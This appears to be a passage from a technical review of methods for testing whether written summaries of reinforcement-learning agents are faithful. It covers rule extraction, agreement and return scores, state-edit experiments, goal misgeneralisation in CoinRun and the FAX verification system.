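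They then tested 147 people. In the HIV task, 78% described comparing each new case with similar examples, and only one person described inferring a goal. Participants who saw the examples chosen for imitation predicted 45% of the actions, compared with 33% for the other set and 25% for random guessing. In the grid world, the choice of examples made no difference (38% and 37%, against 20% for random guessing), but accuracy varied with the method participants described. The 20 who described inferring a goal were right 66% of the time, while the 11 who described imitation were right 27% of the time. Those who looked for a goal may also have been more attentive, so the method may not explain the whole gap.

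People and language models also differ as readers. Hase and colleagues found that people were better at predicting people's answers and models were better at predicting models' answers, by an average of about 13 points. If the summary is for human users, a good result with a language model should be confirmed in at least a small test with people.

Written summaries can also suit different readers, because they mix rules with goals. According to its summary, the goal-directed Unlock agent turns towards the nearest key or door, minimising distance. Suppose again that the key is three tiles ahead and two to the left. A reader who applies the turning rule will predict a left turn, while one who treats minimising distance as the goal and plans the shortest route will predict a step forward. At most one can be right, so an evaluator who used only one reader would credit or blame the summary for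 that reader's interpretation.

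## Turning the description into rules and running them

If a description says what the agent does and when, an evaluator can write it as if-then rules and work out which action they give in any state. Readers can interpret the same sentence differently, whereas a program running the rules gives the same result every time. Researchers often build simpler models like this to stand in for trained policies, and decision trees are the most common form in the survey by Saulières. Researchers usually derive these models directly from the network, but when the rules come from a text, their scores are also evidence about the text.

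The rules can be scored in two ways. One score is action agreement, the share of states in which the rules choose the agent's own action:

Agreement = (1/|S|) Σ_{s ∈ S} 𝟙[π_rules(s) = π_agent(s)]

Here S is a set of test states, and π_rules(s) and π_agent(s) are the actions that the rules and the agent choose in state s. Many papers call this score fidelity, and *ReShap* (2026) defines it the same way. The other score is the return from running the rules in the environment in place of the agent.

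Like a reader's accuracy, agreement is a crude measure for agents that sample their actions. The evaluator can instead compare action probabilities, or check whether the rules give the agent's most probable action.

### From recordings to text to rules

Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, generated texts about trained agents, converted them into rules and measured both scores. Their tasks were MountainCar, Lunar Lander, CartPole (keeping a pole upright on a cart by pushing the cart left or right) and a simulation of mobile-phone antennas. A user asks a question such as "When will you uptilt?", and a language model turns it into a database query that fetches the recorded steps in which the agent took that action. The language model is used only to write this query, and ordinary algorithms and a template produce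 the answer.

The program first divides each measurement into levels, such as low and high. An expert can set the thresholds, or the program can use the median or a small decision tree to find the values that best separate the agent's actions. CartPole has four measurements (the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and rate of turning), so two levels each give 16 possible combinations.

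A clustering algorithm then groups similar steps. Within each group, the program keeps the most frequent combinations. In the later experiments, it keeps enough of them to cover 70% of the group. Any measurement that has the same level in all of these combinations becomes part of a condition, and the template turns the condition into words. For example, part of the answer about tilting an antenna up is that interference is below medium and signal quality is low. Terra and colleagues also tried three language models for writing the text, but the models left out some of the information and made mistakes in the rest.

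To turn the text back into rules, the program pairs each condition with its action and gives the pair a weight. The weight that worked best was the fraction of the time the agent took that action when the condition was met. If a state meets conditions for several actions, the program adds up the weights for each action and picks the action with the highest total. If a state meets no condition, it uses the nearest condition, measured by the distance to the middle of that condition's levels.

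Besides agreement and return, Terra and colleagues measured two aspects of the text's quality: uncovered states, the share of recorded states that meet no condition, and duplicated conditions, which appear under more than one action. If the text gives the same condition for pushing left and pushing right, a reader can't tell which push to expect, although the program can still select one by weight.

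The program also has information the reader lacks. The text describes signal quality as "high", whereas the rule contains a number. Terra and colleagues mention that an expert might put the threshold at 13 decibels when the data separate better at 10. A reader who assumed 13 would then misjudge every state between the two. The scores therefore apply to the text together with its hidden definitions, and printing the thresholds would make the test fairer.

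The nearest-condition fallback also makes the text look more complete than it is. In Lunar Lander, 17% of the recorded states met no condition, so the fallback supplied their actions. Reporting agreement only for states that met a condition would show how well the text itself predicts the agent's actions.

An earlier method had no such gaps but sometimes failed to produce an explanation. *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017) introduced this method, known as APE, which lets a robot answer questions about its own policy. APE looks for the shortest logical expression that covers every recorded state in which the agent took the action in question. When Terra and colleagues applied it to CartPole and MountainCar with two levels per measurement, it produced no explanation for either task. Every combination of levels had occurred with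 at least one of the actions, and the shortest expression that covers every combination is "always".

The clustering method avoids this by ignoring infrequent combinations. That makes the text more useful, but giving no description, as APE did, was arguably more accurate, because every condition for the action had exceptions at that level of detail. When Terra and colleagues made their own method include every recorded combination, it covered every state, but average agreement across the tasks fell from 67.4% to 63.1%.

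### Rules that usually agree with the agent but fail the task

In CartPole, the clustering rules chose the same action as the agent in 73.2% of recorded states, compared with about 50% for a coin toss. But when the rules controlled the cart, they earned only 17.4% of the highest return. The return in CartPole is the number of steps the pole stays up, up to a limit of 500, so the rules kept it up for at most 87 steps on average.

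One reason is that errors compound. If rules agree with the agent 90% of the time and the disagreements are independent, the chance of 20 steps without a disagreement is 0.9²⁰, or 12%. At 73.2% agreement it is 0.2%, and the first disagreement comes at about the fourth step on average. A single wrong push may not topple the pole, but it leads to a state the agent would have avoided. The recordings contain few such states, so the rules fit them poorly and are more likely to err again. Agreement measured on the agent's own recordings does not include this effect.

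A standard result in imitation learning, which trains one policy to copy another, puts a limit on the damage. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, proves a version for rules extracted from a trained agent:

J(agent) − J(rules) ≤ 2 R_max ε / (1 − γ)²

J is the expected return, R_max is the largest possible reward or penalty in one step, and ε is the fraction of states the agent visits in which there is a disagreement. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less, so roughly the next 100 steps matter when γ = 0.99. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) accounts for the number of chances to disagree, and the other for how long the consequences of one disagreement can last.

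This worst case is usually too pessimistic to be useful. With γ = 0.99, rewards between −1 and 1, and 10% disagreement, the formula gives a maximum loss of 2,000, but the returns of any two policies can differ by at most 200. With the same γ and rewards, the formula gives a limit below 200 only when disagreement is below 1%.

The exact equation behind the bound is more informative. For an agent that always takes its most probable action,

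J(agent) − J(rules) = (1/(1 − γ)) Σ_{s ∈ D} d(s) A(s)

D is the set of states where the rules and the agent disagree, and d(s) is the share of time that the agent spends in state s, with later steps counting less. A(s) is how much more return the agent's action in s would earn than the rules' action if the rules made every later choice. A disagreement doesn't reduce the return if both actions are equally good, but one in a decisive state can eliminate it. Garrido-Merchán computed these terms exactly in a small key-and-door task with 16,944 reachable states. The resulting limit on the loss was typically about 13,700 times tighter than the limit from the worst-case formula.

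In the Unlock task, the goal-directed agent's successful episodes take about 17 steps, and only one of those steps has to open the door. Rules that copy all the other actions but never open the door would agree with the agent 94% of the time in these episodes and still earn a return of zero.

Replacing probabilities with fixed rules can also cause failures. Suppose an agent turns left 60% of the time in one view, and turns right 60% of the time in the view it sees after that turn. Rules that always choose the most probable action will alternate between left and right until time runs out, whereas the agent will probably leave the loop within a few steps. A low return may therefore mean that the rules left out the agent's randomness, even if the text mentioned it.

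### Rules that earn a similar return in a different way

In the antenna task, the agent takes 20 steps. At each step, it can tilt an antenna up or down by one degree or leave it alone, and it receives a reward of up to 0.6 for signal strength and up to 0.4 for signal quality. The table includes the F1 score, which combines precision (how often the agent took an action when the rules chose it) and recall (how often the rules chose an action when the agent took it).

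| Rules | Action agreement | F1 | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| APE, two levels | 72.0% | 60.2 | 10.54 |
| Clustering, two levels, adjusted to reduce duplicates | 70.4% | 59.3 | 10.88 |
| Clustering, six levels, adjusted to raise F1 | 80.2% | 70.7 | 10.10 |
| Clustering, six levels | 78.9% | 69.5 | 9.94 |
| The agent itself | – | – | 11.08 |

The rules that agree least with the agent achieve the highest return, within 2% of the agent's own. A high return therefore doesn't show that a description is faithful, since the text behind these rules is the worst of the four at describing which way the agent tilts the antennas.

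Terra and colleagues publish no margins of error for these returns, so some of the differences could be noise. They also don't report the return when the antennas are never moved. If it were about 10, all four sets of rules would look successful regardless of the texts they came from. Running the simulation with a policy that does nothing would show whether this is the case.

The MountainCar results show a similar pattern. Going from two levels to five raised F1 from 61 to 87 but shortened the average episode only from about 139 steps to 138. With six levels, F1 was almost unchanged at 86, but the rules needed about 163 steps. Even in CartPole, the thresholds that gave slightly higher agreement (74.0% instead of 72.4%) led to a lower return (14.7% of the maximum instead of 20.1%).

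Different policies can earn similar returns because most tasks can be done in more than one way. If the key is directly behind an Unlock agent, the agent can face it by turning left twice or right twice, and both take the same time. Rules made from a summary that gets the direction wrong would then earn the same return as the agent but disagree with it on both turns. The policy can also change while the return stays level. Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, extracted rules from agents throughout training and found that the rules kept changing after the return had levelled off.

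Rules can even achieve a higher return than the agent. In the key-and-door task, Garrido-Merchán's program edits the extracted rules and keeps an edit only if it raises the return. When the agent's training had been cut short, the edited rules outperformed the agent in all 15 runs. This helps anyone who wants a better controller, but the edited rules describe the agent less well wherever they improve on it, so a return above the agent's is a sign of a mismatch, just as a return below it is.

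Return is still worth measuring because it can reveal that the rules omit a decisive step, even when the omission barely affects agreement. To find out why the return is low, the evaluator can let the rules choose the actions and check at each step what the agent would have done. This is easy for a policy without memory, which needs only the current observation. If agreement is 90% in the agent's recordings but 50% in the states that the rules reach, the text probably describes normal operation well but gives little information about recovering from mistakes. Garrido-Merchán uses the same procedure to collect training data when a task has too many states to list.

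### Testing on the same recordings

Terra and colleagues took their test states from the same recordings that supplied the conditions and weights, so their agreement figures are probably somewhat too high. They also used these recordings to choose the weighting formula, the 70% cut-off and the number of levels. One of their two refinements moves the thresholds to maximise F1 on the same data.

The episodes used to measure return also overlap with the recordings. The recorded episodes use random seeds 0, 1, 2 and so on until they total 10,000 steps, and the ten test episodes use seeds 0 to 9, so the rules are tested from starting positions already in the data. If the CartPole agent always balances the pole for the full 500 steps, there are only 20 recorded episodes, and half of them share a starting position with a test episode.

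This reuse matters more when the rules are more detailed. Two-level rules for CartPole can distinguish only 16 situations, so they can memorise little of the 10,000 recorded steps. Lunar Lander has six continuous measurements and two yes-or-no ones, so dividing each continuous measurement into six levels gives 186,624 combinations, and the rules' conditions and thresholds can more easily fit chance patterns in the recordings. The reuse also can't explain the low return in CartPole, since familiar starting positions should only have helped. Testing on new episodes with new seeds would remove the doubt with very little effort, at least in the three simple tasks.

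### When the description is ordinary prose

Summaries that follow a template are straightforward to convert into rules, because each phrase stands for one condition. The SySLLM summaries are free prose, so whoever translates them has to make decisions that the text leaves open. For example, the summary of the short-sighted Unlock agent describes it as turning at obstacles, but a rule must also specify which way it turns. The translator could choose left, right, a random direction or whichever side is free, and each choice would give different scores.

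A language model that has information about the task can also fill gaps in a summary without anyone noticing. Suppose a summary of a policy for Unlock never mentions picking up the key. The model adds a rule for picking up the key because it has information that the door is locked, and the program opens the door. The program then gets a good return because of the added rule, even though the summary left out that step.

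A phrase such as "goes to the key" can leave out much of the skill involved. Garrido-Merchán extracted nine rules for DoorKey, a MiniGrid task in which the agent must unlock a door and reach a goal behind it. The rules came from an 8 × 8 grid but got average returns of 0.947 on 6 × 6 grids and 0.988 on 16 × 16 grids. Decision trees that referred to squares by their coordinates had returns of zero on the new sizes. The nine rules transfer because they refer to objects, but they also use a search program that finds the shortest path to the key, the door or the goal. If a translator turns "goes to the key" into the same kind of search, the translated program will take the shortest path to the key even if the agent wanders.

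An evaluator can measure how much the translator contributes by having it write a program from the environment description alone, much like the baseline in which a reader predicts actions without a summary. If this program earns the same return as the one based on the summary, the return is not evidence that the summary is accurate. The evaluator can also plant a false sentence in the summary to check whether the translator follows it. For example, if the summary says that the agent drops the key whenever it sees the door, a faithful translation should fail the task.

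It also helps to have the translator mark which sentence each rule comes from and write no rules for states the description leaves unspecified, so that the evaluator can count those states as uncovered. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), which covers translating written restrictions on AI agents into formal rules, adds a check in the opposite direction. A model that has not seen the original text describes each formal rule in words, and the program compares this description with the original. This should catch invented rules, though a model that shares the translator's assumptions might misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way.

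### Graphs, programs and logic rules

A description that is exact from the start does not need to be translated into rules. *A novel policy‑graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions* (Liu, McCalmon and colleagues, 2023) describes a policy as a graph. Its method, CAPS, takes at most 500 recorded steps and groups similar states into nodes. Arrows between the nodes show which actions the agent takes, how often, and where they lead. Each node has a label made of phrases the user supplied. In MountainCar, for example, the agent always stops accelerating in the state labelled "High up on the left slope" and "Moving left slowly".

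Liu and colleagues measured agreement over about 2,000 steps in each of five tasks and averaged the results over ten graphs. CAPS matched or beat two earlier graph methods in every task except Cliffworld, a simple grid where one of the other methods could nearly memorise the agent's actions. The graphs also helped people predict the agent's next action in MountainCar, where 87% of participants who saw a graph answered correctly, compared with 3% of those who didn't.

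However, the agreement score does not measure whether the labels are accurate. CAPS forms the groups from the numerical states and adds the labels afterwards, and Liu and colleagues point out that the phrases have no effect on agreement. A graph with every label wrong would score just as well. Some labels also give very little information. For one group of CartPole states, the method of Hayes and Shah gave no explanation, while CAPS produced a label that includes "cart is either moving left or right", which is true of practically any moving cart. To test the labels, an evaluator would have to build the rules from their wording instead of the numerical groups.

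Programs can express habits that neither simple rules nor graphs of this kind capture. For example, an agent might walk left until it hits a wall, then right until it hits the other wall. In the middle of the room, the same view can lead to either action, depending on the agent's direction. A rule based only on the current view would be wrong about half the time there, but a program can store the direction.

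Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, had language models write Python programs that could explain an agent's observed actions. Their method, ROTE, weights each program by how well it fits those actions. In each state, the program's chosen action gets a probability of 1 − ε and the other actions share the remaining ε, so a few wrong predictions don't rule a program out. ROTE then combines the predictions of the best programs. In a grid world called Construction, the single best program worked about as well as a combination of 30 and is easier to read.

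The table shows how often the predictions were correct. The ROTE columns are for DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, and the last column is for the best of three models that predicted the action without writing a program. Predictions for scripted agents and people cover the next several steps, and those for language-model agents cover only the next step.

| Whose actions | ROTE, directly from observations | ROTE, with a prose description first | Language model without a program |
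|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agents in Construction | 47.9% | 52.2% | 34.0% |
| People in Construction | 29.6% | 32.9% | 17.6% |
| Language-model agents doing household tasks | 53.7% | 16.0% | 33.3% |

The results show how hard it is to recover a rule from behaviour, although these agents were not reinforcement-learning policies. Each scripted agent followed one of ten short programs that the researchers had written, so a perfect description existed, but ROTE still got only about half of the actions right. The models were old and had only 8 to 16 billion parameters, so current ones would probably do much better. Jha and colleagues chose their settings on 20% of the data and tested on the other 80%, so these figures are more trustworthy than agreement measured on the data that produced the rules.

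The middle column is the most relevant to written summaries. In that version, a language model first described the agent's path in prose, and the programs came from that description. This made little difference in Construction. In the household tasks it removed 70% of the accuracy, probably because the original observations were detailed lists of objects and their relations, and the prose left out details that the programs needed. A policy summary condenses much more than a single path, so a program written from a summary could lose even more.

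Logic rules are exact as well, but a set of sensible-looking rules can still miss most of what an agent does. Veronese and colleagues used a program that searches for the shortest set of logic rules consistent with an agent's recorded actions. They tested it on tasks that included carrying shelves around a simulated warehouse. Under one resulting rule, an agent turns right when it is carrying a requested shelf and the delivery point is to the east.

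Their main score, the activation rate, is how often the rules imply an action when the agent takes it. Unlike agreement, it doesn't penalize rules for also implying other actions, so rules that always allowed every action would score 100%. The warehouse rules still reached only about 30% at the end of training, up from 8% at the start. The rate was much higher for loading a shelf than for moving. Veronese and colleagues explain that loading has one specific purpose, while different movements can have the same result, as three left turns and one right turn do. The rules for loading also held up fairly well in larger warehouses, where the rates for the other actions mostly fell.

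## Changing the situation to test what the agent responds to

The tests described so far compare a summary with what the agent does in its ordinary environment. If two summaries imply the same action in every situation that occurs there, no number of recorded episodes can show which one is right. An evaluator can tell them apart with a state edit, which means changing the situation and running the policy again.

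Testing claims about causes and goals usually requires changing the situation. The claim that an agent turned left because the key was on the left implies that it would have acted differently with the key somewhere else. In recorded episodes where the key is elsewhere, the doors and starting positions also differ, and any of these differences could explain a different action. A state edit avoids this problem by moving only the key.

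### A second key and a mirrored room

The Unlock task has one key and one door, so "turns towards the nearest key" and "turns towards the key" fit the same recordings. To tell the two descriptions apart, the evaluator can take a situation from a held-out episode, put a key on each side of the agent, and see which way it turns. Reading the probabilities of turning left and right directly from the network avoids sampling error.

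If the nearer key is on the left and the agent turns left, it may be choosing the nearer key or simply preferring the left, so the evaluator also has to test it with the keys swapped. The agent may also choose by colour. Ordinary episodes have only one key, which always fits the door, so the agent could have learned to look for a key of the door's colour or for any key. Recordings of these episodes are the same under every rule in this table.

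| Possible rule | Nearer key on the left, both fit | Nearer key on the right, both fit | Nearer key on the left, only the farther one fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns towards the nearest key | Left | Right | Left |
| Turns towards the nearest key that fits the door | Left | Right | Right |
| Turns towards the leftmost key | Left | Left | Left |

For the last column, the door has to be in view, because an agent without memory cannot otherwise respond to its colour.

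The published summary of the short-sighted agent describes a "right-wall method", but recorded right turns are only weak support for it. An agent that turns towards free space would also mostly turn right if the free space was on the right at most of the recorded walls. The evaluator can test this by flipping the whole grid from left to right, along with the agent's position and direction. Suppose the agent turns right at a certain wall with a probability of 80% and left with 10%. After the flip, these figures should stay about the same if the agent has a fixed preference for the right, and swap if it responds to the layout. Both readings of the "right-wall method" (turning right at every wall, and keeping the right hand on the wall) imply that the agent treats left and right differently, so a clean swap would refute both.

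### The agent that ignored the coin

CoinRun is a platform game in which the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and receives a reward only for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, and it learned to reach the coin reliably. When they put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for a goal other than the one that earned its reward. Anyone who had watched only the training levels would have written that the agent seeks the coin. That claim would have passed every test in the earlier sections, because held-out levels of the same kind also have the coin at the end.

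The description "it heads for the end of the level" was ambiguous because the levels end with a wall, so the agent might have been moving right or heading for the wall. When Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the end wall, it kept moving right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall. The critic, a part of the network that estimates future reward during training, assigned its highest values to positions at the wall. Someone who inferred the agent's goal from those values would have wrongly concluded that it was heading for the wall.

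An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it fairly often. In a later paper on the same game, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%. The standard agent's rate is therefore little evidence that it was pursuing the coin, since the small difference could come from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues obtained a similar baseline by counting how often an agent would touch an invisible coin. A test that edits the state therefore needs an estimate of how often the predicted result would occur if the claim were false.

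The same paper also changes other environments to separate possible goals. In one maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. When offered a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time, so it was mostly following colour rather than shape. In another maze, the agent collected keys and received a reward for each chest it opened. It trained with twice as many chests as keys. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it had no use for half of them. A summary saying that it collected keys to open chests would have been wrong about why it collected them. The goal-directed Unlock agent could be tested similarly by starting it with the right key in hand and placing another key in the room.

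Later work shows that it is hard to tell from the training levels alone which goal an agent has learned. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced goal misgeneralization by placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. But Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues found in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) that larger shares could be necessary. They trained agents in three grid worlds, including one where a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in a corner. They call a level distinguishing if an agent that perfectly pursues the wrong goal, such as reaching the corner, can lose reward there. With standard training, the wrong goal persisted in two of the three worlds until about 10% of the levels were distinguishing. In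 the third, 1% was enough.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested individual agents in 122 versions of one maze that differed only in where the cheese was. Some agents found the cheese in some places but not in others. For those agents, the summary "It seeks the cheese" was partly true, and a test that moved the cheese once could have supported or contradicted it, depending on the new location. An Unlock room is small enough for an evaluator to move the key to every free tile and map the results in the same way.

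Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, looked for a representation of the coin inside a CoinRun agent. They trained a second program to decide when the agent should hand control to an expert. One version received the game image and requested help 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. Another version received only the agent's internal representation and requested help 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% without it, mostly near ledges. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's network does not represent the coin at all, which is consistent with the agent's behaviour, though the evidence is indirect.

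Sometimes a policy is simple enough that people can find its mistakes by reading it, before they change the environment. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a decision-tree policy for a grid world in which the goal and a strip of lava never moved during training. The policy solved the task consistently, but its rules showed that it had not learned to look for the goal. The agent got stuck when the goal and the lava were moved, which confirmed this. Nobody can read a neural network's rules this way, so finding the same mistake there depends on changing the environment.

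### From a claim to a prediction

To test a claim this way, the evaluator thinks of another explanation that fits the same recordings, then finds an edit to the situation for which the claim and the other explanation imply different actions. They write down the predicted actions before running the policy, for the same reason they fix thresholds before counting. They then apply the edit to many situations from held-out episodes and compare the policy's actions with the predictions.

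For a policy that gives probabilities, the effect of an edit on an action a is

Effect = (1/n) Σᵢ [ π(a | sᵢ) − π(a | sᵢ′) ]

where sᵢ is one of n situations, sᵢ′ is the edited version, and π(a | s) is the probability of action a in situation s. Suppose the agent turns left 85% of the time when the key is on the left and 30% of the time when the evaluator removes it. The effect is 55 percentage points. Any unfamiliar change might disturb the network a little, so the evaluator should also make an edit that ought not to matter, such as changing the colour of both the key and the door. If that lowers the probability of turning left by 5 points, most of the 55 points still come from removing the key.

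An explanation usually supports predictions about many edits. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, call the ability to make such predictions counterfactual simulatability and measure it with two scores. Let C* be the set of edited inputs for which a reader can infer an output from the explanation. For an edited input x′, h(x′) is the output the reader infers and o(x′) is the model's actual output. Precision is the share of these inferences that are correct:

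Precision = (1/|C*|) Σ_{x′ ∈ C*} 𝟙[h(x′) = o(x′)]

Generality measures how varied the inputs are to which the explanation applies:

Generality = 1 − average of α(x′, x″) over all pairs of different inputs in C*

Here α measures the similarity between two inputs, such as the share of words they have in common. In Unlock, it could be the share of matching tiles. The claim that an agent turns left when the key is two tiles to its left and one ahead might have perfect precision, but it applies only to situations that are nearly alike. The claim that the agent turns towards any visible key applies to a much wider range of situations, so it has more chances to be wrong. The claim "It adapts to its surroundings" implies no particular action after any edit, so C* is empty and there is nothing to score. As with untestable claims, the evaluator should report how many edits led to no prediction.

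Chen and colleagues tested explanations that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave for their own answers. GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people there rarely eat pork for religious reasons. A reader would then expect it to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it answered the opposite. Precision, the share of such expectations that matched the model's answers, ranged from 77% to 84% on yes-or-no questions, where random guessing would get 50%. When the researchers made a model justify an answer it had rejected, precision fell to 38%, compared with 83% for its normal explanations, so the measure does detect bad explanations. Precision had almost no correlation with how plausible people found an explanation (0.01) or with how general the explanation was.

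Precision does not show how many of these outputs a reader could have predicted without the explanation, so the evaluator should again compare predictions made with and without it. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, the predictor sees the model's original answer both times, so the improvement measures only what the explanation adds. An evaluator testing policy summaries can likewise show the reader the agent's original action both times, then ask what the agent would do in the edited situation.

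### Testing stories drawn from heat maps

Researchers interpreted agents in words long before language models wrote policy summaries. They often relied on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influence a network's output. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims based on these maps from 11 papers and found further experimental evidence for only three. Some claims could hardly be tested, such as one that an agent noticed a diver but mistook it for an enemy.

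Atrey and colleagues tested three such stories using versions of Atari games whose state they could edit. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. A well-known story holds that agents learn to open a tunnel through the bricks and aim at it. The map highlighted the tunnel, but the highlight weakened when the researchers shifted the bricks one way and strengthened when they shifted them the other way. Mirroring the screen also did not produce a mirrored map. The highlight apparently depended on the tunnel's position as well as its presence.

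This is good evidence against using the map to support the story, but weaker evidence about the agent's behaviour, because Atrey and colleagues measured the highlight, not where the ball went. To find out whether the agent aims at tunnels, they would have needed to move the tunnel, let the agent play on, and compare how often the ball entered it with a baseline.

Their second experiment did measure behaviour, at least through reward. In Amidar, the player has to cover a network of paths while avoiding enemies, and the saliency maps often highlighted the displayed score. The researchers reset the displayed number, randomised it, froze it or made it count down. All four changes altered the total reward, usually because the agent died early, but the highlights stayed much the same. The agent therefore depended on a number that had no role in the game. A policy summary would be unlikely to mention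 this, so editing features that seem irrelevant can also show what a summary leaves out.

The third experiment tested the claim that enemies stand out more on the saliency map as they come closer to the player. Recordings of one of the five enemies showed a weak correlation in that direction (−0.28), but it disappeared (−0.03) when Atrey and colleagues moved the enemy themselves.

They also warn about edits that change more than the evaluator intended, which they call fat-hand interventions. For example, adding a key to an Unlock room also adds an obstacle, because the agent cannot walk through a key. An agent that turns when a key appears in front of it may only be going round it. Putting a ball in the same place would create the same obstacle without a key, so the difference between the two results would be the effect of the key.

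### FAX and its benchmark

Kim and colleagues automated this kind of test. Their system, Faithful Agentic XAI (FAX), answers questions about an agent's decision, such as why it crafted a pickaxe instead of a sword. A language model decides what information it needs, calls analysis tools, and drafts an answer. It then splits the draft into claims, as in checks against recordings, but tests the doubtful ones by changing the state and querying the policy.

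The planning stage has four tools. SHAP estimates how much each feature of the state contributed to the decision, and HIGHLIGHTS picks out important moments of the episode. Kim and colleagues let both suggest claims but not confirm them, because their output is an estimate and not something the policy did. State editing changes chosen features and returns the policy's new action. MACE searches for a small change that would make the policy act differently. The verification stage may use only state editing and MACE, with at most three calls per claim.

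Each tested claim is corroborated, refuted or inconclusive. Suppose the draft includes the claim that the agent made a stone pickaxe because it wanted to gather iron. FAX can remove the iron from the state. If the agent no longer makes the pickaxe, the claim is corroborated, and if it still does, the claim is refuted. If the test is invalid or ambiguous, the claim is inconclusive. FAX keeps corroborated claims in the final answer, drops or rewrites refuted ones, and either omits inconclusive ones or marks them as uncertain.

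This kind of refutation can be mistaken when an action has two sufficient causes. Suppose an Unlock agent has a key on its left and a wall directly ahead. If the evaluator removes the key, the agent might still turn left because of the wall, even though the key alone would also have made it turn left. Checking the action probabilities or action values helps, since these may change even if the chosen action doesn't. The evaluator can also remove the key and the wall separately and together.

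An edit can support a claim without ruling out other explanations. If removing iron changes the action, the agent may have been targeting iron specifically, or it may respond to any ore. The prompt for the verification stage includes a warning not to treat a claim as conclusively verified just because a few edits failed to refute it.

#### What the benchmark measures

Kim and colleagues tested FAX on CRAFTER-XAI-Bench, which they built on the survival game Crafter. They trained three policies with different rewards, so general knowledge of Crafter is not enough to explain what each one does. Diamond Seeker gets extra reward for progress towards diamonds, Item Hoarder gets extra reward for a large inventory, and Pacifist loses reward for attacking monsters. The benchmark has 41 scenarios, each with a policy, a state and a question. Ten questions are about why the agent did something, 11 about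 what it would do if something changed, 10 about when it would take a certain action, and 10 about what it plans to do.

To score an explanation, Qwen3-32B, the language model that FAX also runs on, derives five predictions from it. Each prediction consists of a claim, an edit to the state and the action that should follow. The policy then runs on the edited states, and the faithfulness score is the share of predictions that match its actions. This corresponds to precision as Chen and colleagues define it. Informativeness, also shown in the table, is a language model's rating of how useful an explanation seems for predicting the agent, regardless of whether it is true.

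| Method | Faithfulness | Informativeness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool outputs shown directly, without a language model | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Language model without tools | 0.14 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Language model with free use of tools | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| FAX without verification | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| FAX with general reflection instead of verification | 0.18 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| FAX | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

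FAX more than doubles the best baseline's score, but its explanations look no better than the others. Explanations produced without verification scored just as well for informativeness and slightly better for fluency, so a reader would have had no reason to suspect that most of the predictions they support are wrong.

The reflection version started from the same drafts but asked the model only to consider what to keep, revise or remove. It was scored in a separate evaluation round, where FAX scored 0.40, so the fair difference between them is 0.22 (95% interval 0.16 to 0.28). The unrevised drafts also scored 0.18 in that round, so rewriting a draft without new evidence evidently did not make it more faithful.

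It is less clear that FAX explanations convey a general understanding of the policy. FAX edits the scenario state to test its claims, and the benchmark then edits the same state to test the explanation. If the final explanation mentions that the agent moves left once the iron is gone, the evaluating model can copy this edit, and its prediction is certain to be correct. Kim and colleagues allow for this in their experiments on tabular data by counting a copied edit as only 0.3 of a normal one, but they describe no such discount for Crafter. They do acknowledge that they have no control in which another method gets the same number of extra queries without aiming them at particular claims.

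The score also has no baseline for edits that leave the agent's action unchanged. Each state has 104 editable features, and many edits probably don't affect the action. If half of the edits had no effect, always predicting the original action would score 0.50 and beat FAX. Counting how often the action changes would show whether this is a serious problem.

Explanations are also tested on different predictions, because the predictions come from each explanation's own claims. An explanation that makes a few simple statements may get easier tests than one that describes a broad strategy. Kim and colleagues point this out and suggest adding a fixed set of test states. This should be the standard method for policy summaries. The evaluator chooses, say, 200 edited situations before reading any summary. For each summary, a reader then uses it to predict the agent's action in every situation.

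#### Other judges and other data

When Qwen3-8B derived the predictions instead of the larger Qwen3-32B, FAX's score fell from 0.46 to 0.28 but was still the highest. The tool outputs scored 0.17, FAX without verification 0.16, and the language model without tools 0.06. The two judges agreed moderately (an intraclass correlation of 0.46), and both belong to the same model family. The ranking therefore looks more dependable than the scores. Kim and colleagues did not test whether the explanations help people. Verification also increased the average number of tokens per answer from about 15,000 to 39,000.

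They repeated the comparison on three tables of personal data, with classifiers that predict diabetes, reoffending and credit risk. Here a prediction only had to give the direction in which an edit would move the classifier's output, so random guessing scores about 0.5. FAX scored 0.70, but the language model without tools had the highest score, 0.74, even though it had no access to the classifiers. It could do well by guessing, for example, that high glucose raises the predicted risk of diabetes, so a good score in this setting may reflect common sense about the subject rather than an explanation of the model.

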